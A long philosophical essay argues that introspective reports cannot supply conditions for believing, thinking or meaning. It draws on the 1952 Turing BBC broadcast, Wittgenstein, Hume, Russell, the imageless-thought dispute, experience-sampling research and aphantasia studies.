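# Why introspection cannot fix when "believe", "think" and "mean" apply, and what can ground attributing beliefs to non-human systems

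## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind ask what it takes for someone to believe, think or mean something. Several mid-twentieth-century philosophers, above all Ludwig Wittgenstein, came to reject a natural answer, that each of us finds out by looking inward. On that view, thinking is whatever we notice going on when we think. A BBC radio discussion from January 1952 contains a short, half-joking version of the problem.

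The BBC recorded the discussion, "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", on 10 January and broadcast it on its Third Programme on the 14th and 23rd. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite led it. The other speakers were the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who doubted that machines could think, and the mathematicians Max Newman and Alan Turing, who had both worked on early computers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the BBC put the audience at about 100,000.

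Braithwaite began by saying that everything depends on what one includes under "thinking", a word that covers many activities. Jefferson did not want to spend long on a definition. He listed some common phrases, such as revolving ideas in the mind, and suggested that thinking is the sum total of what a brain does. This is too broad, since a brain also regulates breathing. Jefferson then asked Turing for a mechanical definition. Turing did not want to give one, and said that if he had to, he could probably say only that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He did not see why the speakers needed to agree on a definition. In his view, they needed to separate the properties of a brain that interested them from those that did not, such as its having the consistency of cold porridge.

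The speakers read from a script, so the remark was not a slip of the tongue, although the surviving typescript has a note that nobody had checked it against the broadcast version.

The remark contains two ideas. The first is that an introspective report makes a poor definition. Even if Turing really did notice a buzzing, a listener who notices only words, or pictures, or almost nothing can't tell from this whether she thinks, and a man with ringing in his ears has a buzzing whether he is thinking or not. Wittgenstein suggests in *The Blue Book* that people give such answers because a noun makes us look for a thing that corresponds to it, so when asked what thinking is, we search our heads for something to point at.

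Turing also suggested that perhaps we can do without a definition. He gave little argument for this and went straight on to describe his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being by answering typed questions. IEEE Spectrum reports that several of the listeners the BBC polled complained that the speakers had avoided defining the word. Their complaint is reasonable. Showing that the buzzing fails to define the word does not answer it, because someone could agree that introspection supplies no definition and conclude that we should find one elsewhere.

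### Looking inward and speaking for oneself

A mental-state term is a word that attributes a state of mind, as "believes" does in "Anna believes the shop shuts at six". Introspection is attention to one's own present experience. Anna's brother, by contrast, finds out what she believes by observing her behaviour, as when he sees her running down the road at ten to six. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, we likewise judge that someone else is happy from her behaviour, while she ordinarily doesn't need to observe her own behaviour to know it.

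An introspective report is a statement of what someone found by introspection, such as "I heard the words in my head" or "I pictured the shop door". It is easily confused with an avowal, which is a sincere first-person statement of a state of mind. When Anna says "I believe it will rain", she has most likely looked at the sky, and her statement can be sincere and true even if she noticed nothing inward. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about fear in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man can inform us that he is frightened without having learned it from his sensations. Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein adds that we do not base such statements on watching our own conduct either. When I say that I am talking to myself, I am not relying on observations of how I behave, though the statement makes sense only because I do behave in certain ways.

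So we can challenge introspective reports without challenging avowals, at least at first. We can take Anna's word for what she believes and still think that a description of her inner life would tell us very little about what believing is.

The attack applies even if introspection is reliable. Philosophers once claimed that people cannot be wrong about their own present states of mind, but hardly anyone accepts that now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1977 study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. All four pairs were identical, but participants favoured the one at one end of the row by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and those asked about it directly denied that it had played any part. This result concerns the causes of a judgement, which nobody should have expected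 introspection to reveal infallibly. Turing's difficulty was different, because even a perfectly accurate description of his buzzing would have been useless as a definition.

A definition would have to supply a condition for applying the term. A condition is necessary if the term never applies without it, and sufficient if the term always applies when the condition holds. Being a mother is necessary for being a grandmother but not sufficient, since many mothers have no grandchildren. For a woman, having a grandson is sufficient but not necessary, since she could have a granddaughter instead. Being the mother of a parent is both necessary and sufficient. If buzzing were sufficient for thinking, the man with ringing ears would be thinking whenever they rang, and if it were necessary, people who never notice a buzzing would never think.

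### Believing, thinking and meaning

Philosophers call a state of mind occurrent when it is happening at a given moment, and dispositional when it is a standing readiness to act, speak or feel in certain ways. A stab of pain is occurrent, and so is running through a tune in one's head. Knowing the alphabet is dispositional, because a person knows it even when not using it, much as sugar is soluble even when dry. This contrast differs from the one between conscious and unconscious states, and *Philosophical Investigations* warns that nothing would be more confusing than to use the words "conscious" and "unconscious" for it. The book also points out that "disposition" can refer to a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains what a person does. To establish that someone was in such a state, we would need to know how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Hardly anyone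 who says that a child knows the alphabet has that knowledge, and most speakers can go only on the child's readiness to recite the letters.

This contrast shows that "believe", "think" and "mean" work differently, and that a single account of "mental states" may fit none of them well.

Anna believes that the shop shuts at six even while she is asleep, doing her accounts, or thinking only about her sore foot. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about knowledge by asking whether a person knows how a rule applies always, day and night, or only while thinking of the rule. He also asks when a person knows how to play chess, and whether they know the whole of chess during each move. These questions sound silly because knowing something doesn't start and stop with a person's thoughts about it. Someone can be in continuous pain since yesterday, and we can ask when the pain eased off. We can also say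 that someone has understood a word since yesterday, but it would be odd to add "continuously". Belief is like understanding in this way. Anna can stop believing that the shop shuts at six if she forgets it or reads a new sign on the door, but she doesn't stop believing it during a phone call about something else.

A telephone call can interrupt Anna's thinking. If she is working out how to fit three errands into an hour, she can break off, take the call, and pick up where she left off. She can do it carefully or in a rush. Here "think" names an activity, and a report of what went on inside her looks most promising as an account of the word's meaning in this use. In "Anna thinks the shop shuts at six", "thinks" means roughly "believes", and the sentence is just as true when she is asleep. Other uses fall in between. In the broadcast, Newman said that a mathematician with a new problem thinks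 about it "for a few seconds, or a few years". Those years include meals, sleep and other work, but they count as one stretch of thinking because the mathematician keeps coming back to the problem.

"Mean" is harder to classify than "believe" or "think". Suppose Anna says "I'll meet you at the bank" and means the river bank. She means it at the moment she speaks, whereas a standing belief persists across occasions. She has known for most of her life that "bank" can refer to the side of a river, but on most days she doesn't mean anything of the kind by it. Yet meaning the river bank was not an activity either, since she could not have been halfway through it when the telephone rang.

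In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein gives the example of a teacher who explains to a pupil how to continue a series of numbers. The teacher can truly say afterwards that she meant him to write a certain number at the hundredth place, even if she never thought of that number. He suggests that the evidence that she meant it includes her having mastered the relevant arithmetic and having taught other people to continue such a series in the usual way. He concludes that nothing is more wrong-headed than to call meaning a mental activity, and adds that we could equally speak of an activity of butter when its price goes up. In another passage he invites the reader to say "Mr. Scot is not a Scot" while trying to mean the first "Scot" as a common noun and the second as a name. He reports that he blinks with the effort. We make no such effort when we say the sentence in the ordinary way,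 yet we still mean each word.

### What makes it true, what entitles us to say it, how we learned to say it

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three questions about a word as one: how someone learns it, what justifies applying it, and what makes it true of something. A child might learn "gold" from her grandmother's ring. A prospector who puts acid on a nugget and sees no reaction has some justification for calling it gold. The nugget is gold because its atoms have 79 protons, which the child doesn't know and, for most of history, prospectors didn't know either.

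We can ask the same questions about Anna. She and her brother presumably learned the word "believe" from adults who applied it to people who hurried, hesitated, insisted, and sometimes got things wrong. Wittgenstein says that we all learn the expression "to say something to oneself" as children, and that nobody supposes the person who teaches it to us tells us what takes place inside. Her brother is entitled to say that she believes the shop shuts at six because he saw her running, or because she told him. But philosophers don't agree on what makes it true that she believes this, as they do on the 79 protons that make something gold. They have proposed a characteristic experience, a bundle of dispositions, a state with the right causes and effects, and a place in the best interpretation of everything she does.

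This separation is open to dispute. *Philosophical Investigations* distinguishes symptoms from criteria. A falling barometer is a symptom of rain, because we learned from experience that the two go together. The look of rain and its wet, cold feel are more closely connected with the word "rain". They can deceive us, but it is a matter of definition that the false appearance is an appearance of rain. If some of our grounds for saying that a person believes something are like the look and feel of rain, then the meaning of "believe" partly fixes what entitles us to say it, and the comparison with gold is misleading. That would still need to be shown, which is hard for someone who has never separated the questions.

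People do confuse a test for thinking with a definition of it. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) recounts that in 1956 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Claude Shannon called Turing's test "the Turing definition of thinking". Four years earlier, Turing had told a radio audience that he did not want to define thinking. A machine's success in the test might entitle us to say that it thinks, whereas a definition would tell us what makes that true. A good way of finding out that something is true need not reveal what makes it true, as the prospector's acid shows. People also overlook this in their own case when they reason that, because they can tell they are thinking without watching what they do, whatever they notice inside must be what thinking is.

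The thesis is that what people find when they introspect is too vague, and varies too much between people and occasions, to supply a condition that makes it true that someone believes, thinks or means something. If there is such a condition, it lies outside what introspection finds.

This rules out one answer to the question of what makes such statements true, but doesn't supply another. It also leaves open what entitles us to attribute a belief. How we learned the words is only limited evidence of what makes them apply. If we learned "think" by watching other people, that is some reason to doubt that the word stands for a private experience. It isn't conclusive, because we learned "gold" from rings, and whether something is gold still depends on something hidden.

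### Why non-human systems make the question pressing

We rarely ask what makes it true that another person thinks or believes something. Wittgenstein argues that being told a friend is not an automaton would give us almost no information. On his view, we treat our friends as having minds rather than holding the opinion that they do. We form opinions afterwards, about whether one friend is in pain or another is lying. In *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, Ball recalls a similar but lighter remark Turing made in 1950, that we regard one another as thinking by "polite convention".

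It works because the marks of belief usually occur together in human beings. A person who says that the ice is thin also steps round it, warns her children off it, is surprised if a lorry drives across, and can recall the last time somebody fell through. We have therefore not needed to decide which of these marks matter, or whether something behind them does. *Philosophical Investigations* makes the general point that the use of a word is clearly laid down only for normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the less clear it is what we should say. Weighing cheese to price it, for example, would lose its point if lumps of cheese often swelled or shrank suddenly for no reason.

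Features that occur together in human belief can already occur separately in animals. Wittgenstein says that a dog believes its master is at the door, then asks whether it can also believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. Most readers will hesitate to answer, and it is not obvious what further fact about the dog would help them decide.

The loosening goes further with machines, and in 1952 ordinary usage was of little help. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes an Oxford dictionary definition of the time that contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. *Can Machines Think?*, a 1952 article in the journal *Philosophy*, used that definition to explain why people balk at the idea of a thinking machine, and allowed that the puzzle was partly of our own making. If "machine" means something that does not think, examining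 a particular machine could never help settle whether it thinks. That seems a bad way to reach a conclusion about a new kind of object. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But a shift in what people are comfortable saying would not show whether they had learned something about machines or had only begun to use the word more loosely.

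The speakers in the broadcast had already met this kind of disagreement. Turing predicted that if he explained in detail how a machine could spot an analogy, his listeners would accept that a machine could do it but say they wouldn't call it thinking. Newman compared them to someone who looks at the mosaics at Ravenna through binoculars and says they are not pictures, only little coloured stones with cement in between. The comparison shows that simple parts do not rule out thought, but it doesn't show that thought is present, since many arrangements of coloured stones are not pictures. Two people could know everything about how such a machine works and still disagree about whether it thinks. A language model, an AI system trained to continue text, can produce the sentence "I believe it will rain" without ever having taken an umbrella because it expected rain. Our habits with one another give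 little guidance on whether that sentence expresses a belief, so we may need either a stated condition for belief or a good account of why we can continue without one.

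## What people report when they look inward

The thesis rests on the factual claim that people who attend to their own believing, thinking or meaning either find little they can describe or find different things. Philosophers who defined belief by an inner feeling expected instead that anyone who looked would find the same thing.

### The feeling of believing

David Hume gave the best-known version in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In Hume's theory, ideas are faint copies of impressions, his word for sensations, passions and emotions. Someone who imagines that the river has flooded can have the same ideas as someone who believes it has. Hume argued that belief can't be an extra idea, because we can combine ideas as we please and could then believe whatever we liked. He concluded that believed ideas feel livelier. They usually get this liveliness from something we are perceiving now,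 as when the sight of smoke enlivens the idea of fire. Hume imagined two people reading the same book, one as true history and the other as fiction. Both take in the same ideas, but the person who reads it as history conceives them more vividly.

Many readers have had the opposite experience. A novel can be gripping, and a history of the corn trade can be dull even to a reader who doesn't doubt it. Hume came to see part of the difficulty. In an appendix to the *Treatise* he withdrew his claim that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity, and said it would have been nearer the truth to say that they differ in feeling. He tried several words for this feeling, among them "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", and admitted that he could not explain it perfectly. He said its proper name was "belief", a term that everyone understands well enough in common life. That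 may be so, but then the definition helps only people who already know how to use the word.

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell considered someone who believes, in images rather than words, that it will rain. She has images of the look of rain, the wetness and the patter of drops. She could have the same images when remembering that it rained, or when simply accepting that rain occurs. Russell therefore attributed the difference to feelings that accompany the images, at least one each for memory, expectation and bare assent. He said he could not analyse the sensations that made up these feelings, though he did not rule out an analysis. He still believed in the feelings because expecting rain has different effects from merely entertaining the idea, and he thought that different effects required some difference in the states themselves. That is plausible, but the difference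 could lie in the brain without anyone feeling it.

### The dispute over imageless thought

Between Hume's book and Russell's, psychologists began to put such questions to other people in laboratories. The most ambitious attempt started in 1901 in Oswald Külpe's laboratory at Würzburg. The observers were mostly professors and advanced students practiced at describing their own experience. They did a short mental task and then immediately described everything that had gone through their minds.

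Karl Marbe had his observers make simple judgements, such as which of two weights was heavier. They did this easily and reported various sensations and images, but Marbe found nothing in the reports that marked an experience as a judgement. Henry Watt gave people a word and asked them for a related one, such as the name of a class to which the thing it named belonged. He divided each trial into four stages and had them describe one stage at a time, so that they had less to remember. They often reported surprisingly little about the stage in which they searched for an answer. Once they had taken in the instructions, the answer tended to just come. Karl Bühler read out aphorisms and difficult questions, waited for a yes or no, and then asked his observers what had happened. They often said that they had understood the sentence without having any word or image in mind that could have carried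 its meaning. Psychologists called such experiences "imageless thought".

Edward Titchener, who ran Cornell's laboratory, did not believe in imageless thought. He held that conscious experience consists of sensations, images and simple feelings, and his own mind was unusually full of pictures. In lectures published in 1909, he described his image of meaning itself as "the blue-grey tip of a kind of scoop" digging into some dark, plastic material. His student Helen Clarke reported in 1911 that when her observers looked carefully at the supposedly imageless states, they found faint images and bodily sensations. In the same year Edmund Jacobson, another of his students, had observers describe what happened as they took in words and sentences. He told them to put any statement about what a word meant in parentheses and to use the rest of the report for the experience itself.

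Jacobson's parentheses show why collecting more reports could not settle the dispute. To a psychologist at Cornell, an observer who said "I knew that he meant the river" had reported what she understood but had not yet described any experience. By that rule, a Würzburg report of an imageless thought was incomplete. A psychologist at Würzburg could answer that the rule excluded the very thing in dispute, and that anyone who searches long enough for an image will eventually produce one. Each side could therefore explain away any report the other offered. Choosing better observers would not have helped, because Cornell psychologists could dismiss untrained people as careless, and Würzburg psychologists could say that people trained at Cornell had learned a theory along with the method. Deciding between the two sides required a way to check for a faint image without asking the observer, which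 nobody had.

In a chapter of Hurlburt's book *Sampling Inner Experience in Disturbed Affect* (1993), Monson and Hurlburt argued that the observers in the two laboratories had given rather similar descriptions and that the professors disagreed about how to interpret them. This challenges the usual conclusion that introspection gave opposite results in the two laboratories. If Monson and Hurlburt are right, the dispute is weaker evidence that people's experiences differ than textbooks suggest. It is still good evidence that the descriptions were too indefinite to settle the question, since both professors could fit them to their own theory.

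### Sampling ordinary moments

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has spent decades on a method meant to avoid these troubles, which he calls Descriptive Experience Sampling. A volunteer carries a beeper that sounds at random during an ordinary day. At each beep she jots down notes on whatever she was experiencing at the moment it began. Within 24 hours an interviewer questions her about that day's moments, typically six, and they repeat the procedure on several more days. Nobody sets her a task or tells her in advance to look for thoughts.

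Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used the method to examine ten moments from each of 30 students, chosen from a stratified sample. Five kinds of experience were common. Each occurred in about a quarter of the moments, and one moment could contain several. Inner speech is talking to oneself silently, and inner seeing is having a visual image. Feelings are experiences of emotion. Sensory awareness is attending to a sensory quality for its own sake, such as the weight of a mug. Unsymbolized thinking is having a definite thought without words, images or other symbols.

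Individual students differed widely from the averages in how often they reported each of the five. Hurlburt wrote in *Psychology Today* in 2011 that some students never reported inner speech, while others reported it in as many as 75% of their moments. But each student was sampled at only ten moments. If all 30 students talked to themselves a quarter of the time, one or two would be expected to report no inner speech by chance. About one in ten studies of this size would also include a student who reported it in seven or more moments. The result therefore supports real variation across the group, but it can't establish that any particular student never talks to herself.

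Unsymbolized thinking matters most here because it seems to be the imageless thought of Würzburg, reported by people who had no stake in that dispute. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, describe a woman they call Abigail, who is wondering whether her friend Julio will drive his car or his pickup truck that afternoon. She has no word for Julio or the truck in mind, and no picture of either. Yet she is sure that she is wondering which vehicle Julio will drive, and not thinking about whether she likes him or about the dent in his door. She can say nothing further about how the wondering takes place.

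In their transcript of an interview with another woman, Evelyn, she was consistent about what she had been thinking but unsure how the thought had come to her. When the beep sounded, a television commercial for an internet provider was on, and she was wondering how much cheaper it was than her cable company. During the interview she worded this thought in four or five different ways, all with the same meaning. People who report inner speech, by contrast, soon learn to give the exact words with confidence and keep to them. When the interviewer asked how the thinking came to her, Evelyn turned up her palms and said, uncertainly, that she was just thinking about it.

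Abigail and Evelyn can say exactly what they were thinking but almost nothing about what the thinking was like. Their reports are therefore vague only about the experience of thinking, which is what a philosopher who wants to define thinking by introspection needs to know about.

It is also doubtful whether Evelyn was describing an experience at all. Hurlburt and Akhter insist that she was, and that an unsymbolized thought is as directly present to the thinker as an image. A Wittgensteinian could take "I was wondering if it's cheaper" as an avowal rather than an introspective report. We can't tell from the interview which reading is right, because she would probably have used the same words either way. The philosophical debate over whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond images and inner speech, is about much the same point.

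Neither believing nor meaning is among the five kinds. Evelyn presumably believed throughout that the cable company charged for its service, and meant her own firm by "Cox Cable", but her account of the moment mentions neither, as one would expect if belief is mostly a standing state. The sampled evidence therefore bears directly on thinking as an activity, but on believing and meaning mainly through what people leave out.

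### When people describe themselves in general

When people are asked how their minds usually work, their answers are very different from what beeper sampling finds. Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, gave 260 students a questionnaire with two questions about each of the five kinds of experience. Students answered one by marking a line from "Never" to "Always" and the other by marking a line from "None" to "All". Inner speech averaged 68.3 out of 100, compared with the 28% that the article cites from the 2008 beeper study. Inner seeing averaged 66.1, feelings 74.3 and sensory awareness 61.9. Only unsymbolized thinking, at 37.8, came close to its sampled frequency.

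Those figures came from different students, so differences between the students could explain the gap. In a study that appeared online in 2021, Hurlburt and colleagues ruled this out by using both methods with the same participants. The questionnaire figures were again far higher. People's ratings of how often they used inner speech were also almost uncorrelated with how often they reported it at the beep. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of estimate could not be reconciled and that questionnaires inflate the frequency of inner speech.

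Critics have replied that the two methods measure different quantities. A mark two-thirds of the way from "Never" to "Always" doesn't mean two-thirds of one's waking moments, just as "I always swear when I hit my thumb" doesn't mean that I swear all day. The samples were also small. With 12 people and an observed correlation of zero, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.57. These are good reasons not to read 68.3 as a percentage of the day or treat the near-zero correlation as established, but they give no reason to trust the questionnaire as a measure of how often people talk to themselves.

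People's reports about randomly sampled moments also depend on the questions they are asked. *Inner Speech*, a review of research on the subject, describes an early study in which college students filled in a short questionnaire each time a beeper went off. They reported some interior monologue in roughly three-quarters of their moments. With Hurlburt's interviews, the figure is usually 20 to 25%. Both methods used random beeps, so sampling alone can't explain the lower figure. A student whose questionnaire mentions interior monologue may count a vague verbal thought as an instance of it. If an interviewer presses her for the exact words, she may withdraw the claim, even if it was true.

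People's general descriptions of their inner speech match their reports in the moment for some features but not others. In *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, 51 people rated their inner speech in general, then rated it again whenever a smartphone app alerted them. General ratings of condensed inner speech, in which thoughts are shortened rather than in full sentences, correlated at 0.69 with ratings at the alerts. The correlation was 0.46 for hearing other people's voices, but only 0.03 for evaluative inner speech, such as criticising oneself. The average score for evaluative inner speech also dropped from about 19 out of 24 in the general ratings to about 12 at the alerts. Perhaps people remember criticising themselves and forget the hours when they didn't.

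### Whether the reports are reliable

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people are bad at describing even their current experience. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he discusses the common impression that we see a broad stretch of our surroundings clearly all at once. But if you look straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from the side, it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before you can tell which card it is. He makes a similar point about memory of dreams. About 70% of the American students in a 1942 survey said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel asked students the same question some sixty years later, fewer than 20% said so. He doubts that dreams themselves changed along with film and television. More likely, many people in at least one of the two groups were wrong about their own dreams.

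Hurlburt agrees with much of this. He also distrusts people's generalizations about their own experience, and he designed his method to exclude them. In the Evelyn interview, for example, the interviewer asked about the mug, and Evelyn said that she always paid attention to it because it was crystal and she liked its weight. When the interviewer asked about that exact moment, she said that she had been aware only of her thought about the two companies. Hurlburt and Akhter regard her first remark as probably false and set it aside. The follow-up question corrected a mistake that a questionnaire would have recorded. Asking about specific moments is a good answer to the evidence about dreams, but a weaker one to the evidence from the playing card, where people misjudge what they can see while they are looking.

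The method has its own weaknesses. Up to a day may pass before the interview, and people leave out things that seem beside the point. Uttl and Kisinger (2010) showed people films of car accidents and found that they seldom mentioned a dry road unprompted, though they were almost always right about it when asked. A volunteer might likewise leave out her inner speech because it seemed too ordinary. The interviewer can also influence the answer. Hurlburt and Akhter point out that Evelyn stuck to her odd description when she could have said that she was thinking in words or pictures, but the interviewer had already told her that one can think without words, so the idea wasn't entirely her own.

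Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tried to settle their differences by studying a single case. They interviewed a young woman, whom they called Melanie, about sampled moments of her experience, and published the transcripts and their arguments over her answers as *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). By the end Hurlburt was still optimistic about such reports and Schwitzgebel still pessimistic, though both had heard the same answers. Like the researchers at Würzburg and Cornell, they had no independent record of the experience to compare with the reports.

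In their 1977 paper, the source of the stockings experiment, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the processes that produce their judgements, but they allowed that people can know the contents of their minds, such as what they feel or what they are thinking about. People often cite the paper as if it settled the question against Hurlburt, though it is mostly about a different question. Wilson later accepted that even the claim about processes had gone too far. Evelyn said she was wondering about the price because she kept seeing commercials for the company. The stockings experiment gives us a reason to be wary of her claim about the cause, but not to doubt that she was wondering about the price. In some reports, content and cause are harder to separate. Another of Hurlburt and Akhter's volunteers, a lecturer they call Charlene, said she was choosing between two sets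 of data by weighing how realistic one of them was against the time it would take to explain. Those considerations may have been in her mind, as she said, without deciding the matter.

### Different experiences or different descriptions

Two people who give different reports may have different experiences, or they may describe similar experiences differently. The philosophical argument depends on which is true, and the best people to study are those who say they lack something most others have.

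People with aphantasia report that they can't form visual images, but some of them may only be taking the question more literally than others do. Schwarzkopf, Yu and colleagues, in *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences*, found that many people report depicting things in their minds without "seeing" them. Such a person could honestly say no when asked whether she sees an apple with her eyes shut, while someone with much the same experience says yes. Schwarzkopf and colleagues propose separating people whose images are faint or unseen from people who have no pictorial representation at all. They also found that people's ratings of vividness go with their other reports, such as how vivid their dreams are. This suggests that the ratings reflect something stable about the person, but it could be a habit of description, since all of these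 measures are self-reports.

Bodily measurements are more informative, because a habit of description shouldn't affect them. Kay and colleagues reported in 2022 that most people's pupils narrow slightly when they imagine a bright shape, as they do when they look at one. The pupils of people with aphantasia reacted normally to real shapes, but the researchers found no such response to imagined ones. A literal-minded use of the word "see" is unlikely to explain that difference. Chang and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of people with aphantasia as they tried to imagine striped patterns. Although these people reported no image, the researchers could tell from activity in the early visual cortex which pattern each was trying to imagine. In people with ordinary imagery, this activity resembled the activity produced by seeing the pattern, but in people with aphantasia it did not. The activity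 in people with aphantasia was most likely unconscious, but the scans can't rule out a faint experience that they would not call an image.

There is similar evidence for inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared people who reported very little of it with people who reported a great deal. Those who reported little were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed, both of which are easier for someone who can say words silently. They were no worse at switching between tasks, where inner speech might also be expected to help. People's reports therefore predicted some differences in performance, which would be surprising if the two groups differed only in how they described themselves.

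Reports also vary within one person. Hurlburt and Akhter note that a volunteer may think without words at one beep and in words at another. She has the same vocabulary and the same interviewer both times, so differences in how people use words can't explain the change. Some of her wordless thoughts may have contained words she didn't notice or had forgotten by the interview. But the simplest explanation of all this evidence is that experience varies a good deal and people's descriptions add further variation.

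If experience does vary, the factual premise has strong support for thinking. One person can work out which train to catch by talking silently to herself, another by picturing the timetable, and a third with nothing in mind that he can describe. All three are thinking about the trains, so neither the words nor the pictures can be necessary for thinking. Counting how often each experience occurs won't show whether any of them could be sufficient.

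If the variation were only in people's descriptions, the premise would survive in a weaker form. Their reports would still be too vague and variable to yield a definition, but there might be a common experience, as Hume supposed, that people notice and fail to put into words. The reports could not prove that it was absent, because they would be equally poor evidence for and against it. Anyone who wanted to define belief by this experience would still have to say how to recognise it, and Hume could only say that its name was "belief".

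## The argument that no inner experience is enough

People's experiences vary, which suggests that no single experience is necessary for thinking. The thesis is also that none is sufficient, which needs a separate argument.

1. If introspection supplied a sufficient condition for a mental verb, there would be an experience that we could identify and that guaranteed that the verb applied.
2. People's reports are too vague and too variable to identify such an experience.
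3. Any experience that we can identify can also occur when the verb does not apply.

The conclusion is that introspection supplies no sufficient condition for believing, thinking or meaning. This argument is a reconstruction. Wittgenstein provides many of the supporting examples but never arranges them this way. He might have disliked the reconstruction, since he says in *Philosophical Investigations* that in philosophy we do not draw conclusions.

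### What variation leaves open

The second premise alone doesn't show that no inner experience is enough for thinking. Even if one person thinks in words and another in pictures, silent words might be enough for thinking, and so might pictures, just as having a grandson or a granddaughter is enough to make a woman a grandmother. To show that silent words are not enough, a critic has to find someone who has the words but isn't thinking, and people who think in pictures are not examples of that.

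In the *Brown Book*, which he dictated in the mid-1930s, Wittgenstein imagines a man who has to fetch cloth that matches a sample he has seen. In one version, the man has a memory image of the colour and says "too dark" or "too light" to himself until a bolt of cloth fits. In another, he has no image but feels a tension that relaxes when he reaches the fifth bolt. In a third, he just looks at five bolts and takes the fifth. We feel that these descriptions omit an essential experience of comparing, yet the more cases we look at, the more we doubt that there is one. This is good evidence that no single experience is common to all comparing, but it doesn't show that tension and relief aren't enough when they do occur. To show that, we need a different case, such as a man whose headache happens to lift as he passes the fifth bolt. He feels tension and then relief without comparing anything.

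The second premise has limits too. The vagueness of a supposed feeling of belief makes it unreasonable to rest a definition on that feeling, but it can't prove that the feeling doesn't exist. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee. We recognise coffee without describing its smell, and someone who believes in a special feeling of belief could say that perhaps we recognise belief in the same way. But when we think we smell coffee, we can go into the kitchen and look, and other people can tell us that we are wrong. If someone calls sudden understanding an indefinable experience, Wittgenstein asks what would count as having the same experience again. This is hard to say for a feeling that has no connection to anything else, and he presses the point much further in his remarks on private language.

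The second premise is also untrue of some experiences. Hurlburt's volunteers could often give the exact words of their inner speech, and people who report images can often say what the images are of. To deal with these clearer cases, the third premise needs examples in which someone has an experience we can describe and the verb still does not apply.

### Thinking

*Philosophical Investigations* compares trying to learn what "think" means by watching ourselves think to trying to learn what "mate" means by closely watching the last move of a chess game without knowing how to play. The comparison is a good one because the observer may already see the whole move, so looking more closely would not help. When a white rook slides to the edge of the board, the same move can end one game but not another. It is checkmate because of where the other pieces stand and what the rules allow.

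Wittgenstein also asks us to say a sentence with understanding, and then to leave out the sentence and do only what accompanied it. Most people find nothing to do. He compares this with singing a tune with expression and then repeating the expression without the tune. Here one might repeat something, such as slower or faster breathing, but the breathing alone would not be a musical performance.

Another of his examples is easier to turn into a counterexample. A writer notices that his pen is blunt and decides that it will do. He may say so to himself, or he may only test the point, pull a face and carry on with a gesture of resignation. Either way, we could say he thought it would do. A conscientious actor playing the writer could test the point, pull the same face, say "it'll do" in his head and make himself feel a little resigned. But he would not think the pen will do, because he knows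 it is a stage pen with no ink in it.

A defender of introspection could reply that the actor's resignation feels different from the writer's. Perhaps a bad actor's does, but if the actor is good, we need something besides the feeling to tell the two men apart. The obvious difference is that the writer expects to write with the pen.

The actor is thinking about something, perhaps his next cue, and in a broad sense of "think" this is enough to make the third premise false. Descartes used the word for everything we are immediately conscious of, including sensations, so in his sense a toothache and Turing's buzzing are both cases of thinking. Few people who ask whether a machine can think, or what Anna thinks about the shop's hours, are using the word so broadly. The premise is much more plausible for thinking that something is so and for working something out, and it should be limited to those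 two senses.

The flash of understanding that sometimes comes when we work something out isn't enough either, though it looks like a better candidate than a resigned mood. *Philosophical Investigations* describes a man to whom light always seems to dawn. He exclaims "Now I have it!" and can then never go on. As far as anyone can tell, he has the experience other people have when they understand, but he doesn't understand. One failure would not show this. If a woman sees how to continue a series of numbers but loses the thread when somebody bursts into the room, we would still say she knew how to go on when she said she did. The man fails every time, even in a quiet room. Her flash may be the same as his, so it can't be what makes it true that she understood.

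### Expecting and hoping

Wittgenstein spends several pages on expecting and hoping, which he thinks are closer to believing than thinking is. A very excited man watches a slow match burn towards some explosive. He is certainly expecting an explosion, though he may have many disconnected thoughts or none at all. Another man expects a visitor this evening but doesn't think about him all day. Saying that he expects the visitor means roughly that he would be surprised if nobody came. *Philosophical Investigations* suggests that a language might sensibly use different verbs for these two cases of expecting, and likewise for different cases of believing and hoping.

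The examples so far show only more variation. Wittgenstein goes further when he asks whether someone could feel ardent love or hope for one second, no matter what came before or after it. He then imagines sitting in his room, hoping that N.N. will come and bring him some money, and asks what would be left of the hope if we cut one minute out of its context. In other surroundings, the institution of money might not exist. He compares this minute with a minute of a coronation, in which a man in robes is crowned with great pomp. In a country where gold is the cheapest metal and people think its gleam vulgar, the same movements with the same objects would not be pompous.

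Someone who has never encountered or heard of money can feel restless and keep glancing at the door, but he can't be hoping for the repayment of a loan. The argument is less convincing for simpler hopes. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. He denied that the copy would have any thoughts, because it would have none of the history that he believed gives thoughts their content. Many philosophers disagree. They would say that a copy of a man waiting for a friend would hope that somebody would come, even if the copy lasted only a minute.

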